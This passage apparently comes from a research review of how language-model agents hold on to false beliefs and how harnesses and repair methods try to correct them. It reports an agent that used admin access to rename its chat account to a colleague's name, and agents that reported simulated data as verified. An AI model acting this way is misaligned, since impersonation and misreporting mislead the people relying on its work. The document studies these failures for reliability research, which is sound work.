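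Wu also looked for missing rules by testing moves that an agent's program ruled out. In the game s5i5, a search through the program rejected 1,369 proposed moves. Wu tried six of them in the real game, which took 187 actions, including setup moves. None of the six changed anything that mattered on the board, so the program had been right to reject them. The test covered only one position in one game, but it illustrates how many actions it can take to look for an unknown rule without a clue to where it is.

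### How people correct false conclusions

People also reach false conclusions in these games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked paid participants to think aloud while playing the public games. The researchers compared 144 completed games by 64 people with 119 completed games by language models in three harnesses, including OPINE-World.

A false conclusion counted only if the player had accepted it, not if it was just a guess. People corrected 11 of 15 such conclusions (73%), and the language models corrected 451 of 593 (76%). In the game cn04, for instance, one participant thought a shape had to enter another before its length could change. The participant later discovered that clicking the shape's white end was enough, and took back the earlier explanation.

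The two percentages are close, but they are weak evidence of whether people or models correct themselves more readily, because both samples contain only players who won. Suppose ten players form the same false belief, five correct it and win, and the other five keep it and lose. A sample of winners would show a correction rate of 100% instead of 50%. The sampling excludes runs like the one in which Opus got stuck on ka59, and the false conclusions that winners never corrected did not prevent them from winning.

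The number of human errors is also small. People corrected 11 of 15, so their underlying correction rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 90%. The models' records contain about five false conclusions per game, compared with one per ten games for people. Liu and colleagues point out that models write their theories down in text and code, where errors are easy to find, while people don't say everything they think. People said they didn't understand a rule at all 79 times, compared with 29 times for the models.

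When people acted to learn something, they had no particular hypothesis in mind 41% of the time, compared with 11% for the models. Exploring without a hypothesis may protect a player from a false theory, because it can reveal effects that the theory gives no reason to look for.

### Stating a rule without testing it

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, November 2026) compares people and a language model at the moment when a level becomes winnable. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has open weights and is small enough to run on one graphics processor. In the game ls20, stepping on a white plus turns a key, and the goal opens when the key matches it. In one run, the model stepped on the plus, concluded that it had collected it, and walked to the goal. The goal opened, as it would have under either explanation, so winning gave the model no evidence about what the plus does.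 The model corrected its mistake only several turns later.

In 9 of 18 human games, the player stepped on the plus again, turning the key a second time, before going to the goal. This takes extra actions but shows what the plus does. The model did so in one of four games. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that people may have a drive to understand, but note that a player could have other reasons for going back.

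They also looked at 50 games in which the model got stuck on a level that could usually be completed. The model had stated a rule in every game. It tested the rule before relying on it in 11 games, tested it partly in 25, and didn't test it in 14. In 32 games it carried on despite contrary evidence in its own record. The counts of tests depend heavily on who reads the games. When other readers reviewed 32 of the 50 games, they found tests in 21, whereas the first readers had found tests in 8.

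A model that gets stuck in a run may still be able to escape. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed games to a point before the end, with the model's conversation intact, and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts without help. Opus might also have recovered in ka59 if someone had restarted it several times from the same position. If a researcher tries a remedy once on a failed run, the model could therefore have about a 50% chance of recovering even if the remedy does nothing.

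Since the model often skipped the test, Aioanei and colleagues trained it to test more, using examples in which it compared its rules with the record and investigated surprises. The share of rules it checked rose from 18% to 82%. But on 30 new games with the same time limit, it completed 55 levels, down from 141. Its typical reply became more than three times as long, which probably left less time for playing. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no chance to learn when a check is worth the time.

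### Misreading the board

An agent can also test its rule properly but misread the result. The model in the study by Aioanei and colleagues often took several actions at once and saw only the board before and after them. On one level of the game vc33, the fourth of seven clicks turned a bar orange and the fifth turned it grey again. The orange bar was in the record, like the clues in sp80, but the model didn't look there until much later, and it lost the level. When the software reported the colour change, the model completed the level in 17 of 20 attempts from that point, compared with 9 of 20 without the hint. Similar hints in three other games made no difference.

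Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that misperception is the main cause of failure in ARC-AGI-3. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20. It failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the board as a grid of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 with a picture, a description of the board and the ability to run code. These results are suggestive, but Banwait tried each format only once.

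Banwait's remedy is a program that describes each board to the model and separates measurements from guesses. It can measure whether two objects have the same shape or whether a wall encloses an area. It can only guess which object is the player or the goal, so it gives each guess with a quick action that would test it. On 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop the program, the measurements were always right, but the guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess. A model that took these guesses as facts would start the game with several false beliefs.

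The program improved scores on whole games much less than the theory suggests. Banwait attributes 72% of the score lost in stalled games to misperception, but the agent scored 59.4% on the public games without the descriptions and 63.5% with them, in one run each. In another of Banwait's tests, a model cleared a hard level in six actions after receiving a full briefing. The briefing explained the game's mechanics as well as what was on the board, so the model may have needed the rules rather than help seeing the board.

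## False beliefs in failed runs of language-model agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". Then it wrote a question addressed to Alex but sent it to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

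The agent acted as if Alex had received the question. If that were true, waiting would have been a sensible way to get an answer. Two observations in the record showed that something was wrong, but the agent didn't react to either.

Alex's silence was also evidence. If a colleague who has received a question answers in any given turn with probability 0.1, the probability of no answer in 81 turns is 0.9⁸¹, or about 0.02%. If Alex never received the question, silence is certain. The 81 turns should therefore have multiplied the odds that the message hadn't reached Alex by about 5,000. Unlike the server agent, whose recoveries fitted both of its hypotheses equally well, this agent received relevant data in every turn and didn't use them.

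A program could do this calculation for the agent. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes one that keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates it by Bayes' rule, and shows the language model only these probabilities instead of the history. But someone has to list the possible states in advance. If the list left out the possibility that the message was misdirected, the program would assign most of the probability to Alex being slow to answer.

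### Errors and unused evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 95 other failed runs. Eighty-eight come from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of language-model agents answer questions using the web, files and code. The other seven come from another collection, MAD. The sample isn't random because it consists of 20 pilot runs of varied length and the first batches the researchers completed.

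The language model Claude coded the runs. A separate instance read the whole record of each run and filled in 38 fields, including the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against that error, and what the agents did with the evidence.

In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 68 (72%) contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent received the evidence and didn't act on it. The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on as before. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

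In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or other faulty state, and only four removed part of it.

This last result is less surprising than it looks, because the collections contain only failures. A run in which the agent corrected its error and finished the task would not have been in the sample. The study therefore can't show how often agents correct themselves.

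The coding is also uncertain because no human coded the same runs, though Who&When includes human labels for the step that decided each failure. Claude's starting point was within one step of the label in 59% of the runs, but it was earlier than the label in 37 of 88. Wang and colleagues explain that the label often marks an action based on a belief already in the plan. Most of the systems date from 2024, so newer agents may use contrary evidence more often.

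Some failures also had a cause outside the agents' beliefs. A simple text search of all 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### New plans that keep the old belief

Some systems detected their own loops. Magentic-One's coordinating agent, for example, keeps a record of progress that often flagged them. But Wang and colleagues found that the agent's new plan typically changed the next action and kept the belief behind the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Chu and colleagues' distinction between re-planning and revising a model explains this failure, because the agent looked for a better action without revising its false assumption.

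If someone had told the waiting agent to try a new plan, it might have sent a reminder in the same chat, worded its message more urgently, or checked for replies less often. All of these plans assume that the chat is with Alex. Checking who had received the first message would have corrected that belief.

Returning to an earlier point in the run often wouldn't help either. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. In the chat example, restoring the agent's memory also wouldn't have corrected the wrong name on the account.

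They see more promise in an independent judge that reads the unused evidence, and estimate that it could have reached the error in 74% of the runs. That estimate is based on Claude's assessment of the records, and nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge.

### Successful runs contain errors too

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares failed and successful runs of coding agents working at the command line. Of the 1,794 runs, 610 succeeded. Seven language models, mostly from 2025, attempted the same 89 tasks with three different harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, and people checked them and made the final decisions.

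A typical failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of failures, was an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer. A lack of knowledge accounted for 24%.

One agent had to create a shared directory. It tried to use sudo, a program for running commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". It concluded that it probably lacked permission. Its next command had two parts. The first would create the directory without sudo, and the second, which would run only if the first succeeded, would use sudo to add a group of users. The agent got the same message, which implied that the directory now existed. But it thought permission had been refused again and created the directory somewhere else.

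In another run, the agent got no such clue until step 23. At step 2, a command to enter the project's directory failed without an error message, and the agent then built a whole website in the wrong place. It saw the first error when it tried to save its work to the project.

Errors alone don't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, because 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

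The true difference in how agents respond is probably smaller than that gap, because Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before a run reached the point from which it never recovered. Successful runs have no such point, so their agents had the whole run to respond.

An agent that responds to a problem can still fail if its diagnosis is wrong. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. This behaviour used more steps than any other after the point of no recovery.

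The error is also difficult to catch from outside. Zhao and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had already passed that point. It detected 18% of the runs that had when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents sometimes repeat a command immediately after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, finds that in six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) this repetition has a cause other than misunderstanding the error message or still believing the command will work.

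Gumaan chose a wrong tool call for each situation and measured how likely the model was to write it before and after the history included the call and its error message. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. This separates two effects:

change in log-probability = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message.

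The total change averaged 17.4, and the call's text accounted for about 14.5 of that, or 83%. The error message added a little more, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and argument. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error message slightly lowered the probability, but the text had a far larger effect.

The models were therefore mostly copying what was in front of them. A repeated call doesn't by itself show that an agent believes the call will work. (Self-delusion is a different error, but it also arises from the agent's own actions in the text it continues.)

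Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 short office tasks with different ways of handling failed calls.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also instruct the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
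| Keep the call but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the call and its error message | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure from the history led to by far the most repeated calls. The model always wrote its most probable continuation, so once the history was the same as before the call, the model made the same call again. Random sampling would have introduced some variety.

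Blocking the call stopped most of the repetition, but the model solved no more tasks because it still couldn't identify what to do instead. Telling the model not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, although the model solved more tasks. The test used only one tiny model and 24 tasks, so these results don't show what a large model would do. The effect of copying was also weaker in the larger models of each family.

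### Correct beliefs and wrong actions

An agent may also have a correct belief about the relevant fact and fail to act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tests gpt-oss-20b for this failure in a small grid world, where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

With beliefs estimated from the model's activations and preferences from its choices, the belief-action gap is

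expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken,

with both values calculated from the model's own beliefs. For example, if moving left is worth 0.9 on average under those beliefs and moving right 0.1, an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.8.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its estimated beliefs did not become more precise with reasoning, and its position became harder to read from its activations. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on its beliefs rather than improve them.

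The measure is rough, however, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated preferences.

A second test avoids this problem by asking the model directly about its surroundings while it reasons. The model's preferred action changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current state was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. In three other examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway.

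The rival explanation is therefore true of some failures. The grid-world model saw the whole grid afresh at each step and had no history in which an old mistake could persist, so it is unknown how many of the long runs this explanation covers. Among the 95 failed runs, it most plausibly applies to the 19 in which an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. To test it on the agent in the company chat, one could restore the run to a point where the agent was waiting and ask it who had received its question. If it named the right person, its belief about the message was correct, and the fault lay in how it chose its actions.

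The study also shows that written reasoning strongly affects the model's choice. The researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when its eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. Text that a harness leaves in place can therefore strongly influence what the model does, whether or not the text is true.

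### Editing the agent's history

Harnesses often edit an agent's history, for example to shorten it or to hand the task to another model, and these edits can also remove old mistakes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when mistakes are removed from the history but not corrected in the world.

The experiment began with 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for one day of the week. Each situation was restored exactly, its history was edited, and GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right.

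With the original history, the score was 50%. A truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, while an empty note made no clear difference. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have already entered the correct value, the score fell to 44%. The agent had less reason to return to an entry that seemed finished, but this can't fully explain the drop, because more of the loss came from other entries.

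In a second experiment, the agent tried to change a database in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The researchers controlled whether the tool's message reported success or failure, and also whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
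| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true, whether it reported success or failure. A false failure message could also make an agent repeat an action. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

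The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in more than whether they were true. Only someone who already knows the correct value can write the truthful note. The note helped mostly with the entry it named, so it did little to help the agent find other mistakes. Pakhomov and colleagues also made each edit with hand-written rules and did not test the summaries that real harnesses produce.

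Repairing an agent's history is safe only if the history still describes what the agent has done to the world. In the company chat, a truthful note would say that the agent had renamed its own account and sent the question to the wrong person. Deleting those two actions from the history would hide them, but the account would still have the wrong name.

### Repairing the plan

Another approach is to find the part of the plan that spreads the error. In *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, Song and Cai (2027) represent a run as a graph that links each step to the steps that use its result. The largest visible error may be far from the step where the problem began.

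Their method, ReCore, considers errors in the results of steps and errors in the links between them, such as relying on the wrong earlier result. Suppose each kind of error shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every step, but also adds 0.3 of its size to the other kind. If both start at the same size, each then grows by a factor of

0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2

per step, and after 32 steps it is about 340 times as large. Either kind would have died out without the other. ReCore looks for a small connected group of steps whose correction reduces this growth factor the most, and gives only that group to a language model to diagnose.

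On artificial graphs with about 26 steps, ReCore selected eight on average. GPT-4o mini identified the step that caused the failure 50% of the time when given the selected steps and 24% when given the full graph. In simulations, correcting the selected steps left an error of 6.3 after 32 steps, while correcting only the largest visible error left an error of 185.

In 80% of 30 runs from Who&When, ReCore's selection included the step that human annotators had blamed for the failure, compared with 60% for a method that selected nearby steps. But Wang and colleagues often traced the error to an earlier step than the annotators did, so a selection that includes the blamed step can still miss where the false belief began.

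Song and Cai tested how well ReCore locates errors, which they had planted themselves in the artificial graphs. They did not let real agents continue with a repaired plan. ReCore also works best when intermediate steps show signs of error. In the company chat, the agent could send its message without any visible error, so ReCore might have had little evidence to use. Even if it had selected the right step, someone or something would still have had to find out who received the message.

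### Keeping beliefs together with their evidence

A harness can also store an agent's beliefs outside the language model, where software can check and withdraw them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, do this with rules of the form "under condition C, action A has effect Y". Each rule carries a record of the observations for and against it. Programmed models that agents check against recorded transitions follow a similar idea, but EvoBelief also controls when a rule may influence the agent's choices:

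1. An unexpected result, or an unknown that matters for a decision, leads the system to propose a rule.
2. The system tests the rule in later tasks or through deliberate experiments.
3. In most environments, the agent may use the rule only after it has held for at least two different objects in at least two separate episodes.
4. If the rule fails, the system narrows it to the cases that the evidence still supports, suspends it or retires it.

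In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. It was holding the mug at a countertop across the kitchen from the fridge. A version without learned rules predicted that the command to cool the mug would work from there. The command returned "Nothing happens", and this version had still not finished the task when it reached its limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had learned from examples with bread and lettuce that the agent must be standing at the open fridge to cool something, so it sent the agent there first. The agent then finished the task in ten decisions total.

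The table shows success rates on 134 household tasks, with and without a separate memory of earlier actions and their results.

| Model | No rules, no memory | EvoBelief, no memory | No rules, with memory | EvoBelief, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 66% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 76% | 55% | 77% |

Memory alone helped, but less than the rules did, and it added little once the agent had them.

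EvoBelief can also revise its learned rules when the environment changes. In a grid world with three keys, only one key opened the door, and after 20 episodes a different key worked instead, without any announcement. In one version of the task, the agent also had to shut the door again and empty its hands before it could lift the target box. EvoBelief succeeded in 62% of episodes before the switch and 95% after it, while the system without learned rules never succeeded. When the old key stopped working, EvoBelief dropped the rule and tested other keys.

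Without these deliberate tests, EvoBelief did no better in the grid world than an agent that never learned any rules. This reliance on tests limits its use where a test is expensive or irreversible. The household and grid worlds also behave predictably, so two successes are good evidence for a rule. If chance affected the results, the system would need statistical tests instead. The researchers also had to build software for each environment to turn its observations into a form the rules can use.

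The belief that Alex had received the question concerns a single event, so the agent can't wait for it to hold in two episodes. EvoBelief keeps such facts in a separate record of the current situation, which it updates from the agent's observations and resets after each task. A similar record could have required the agent in the company chat to point to a message sent to Alex before it started to wait.
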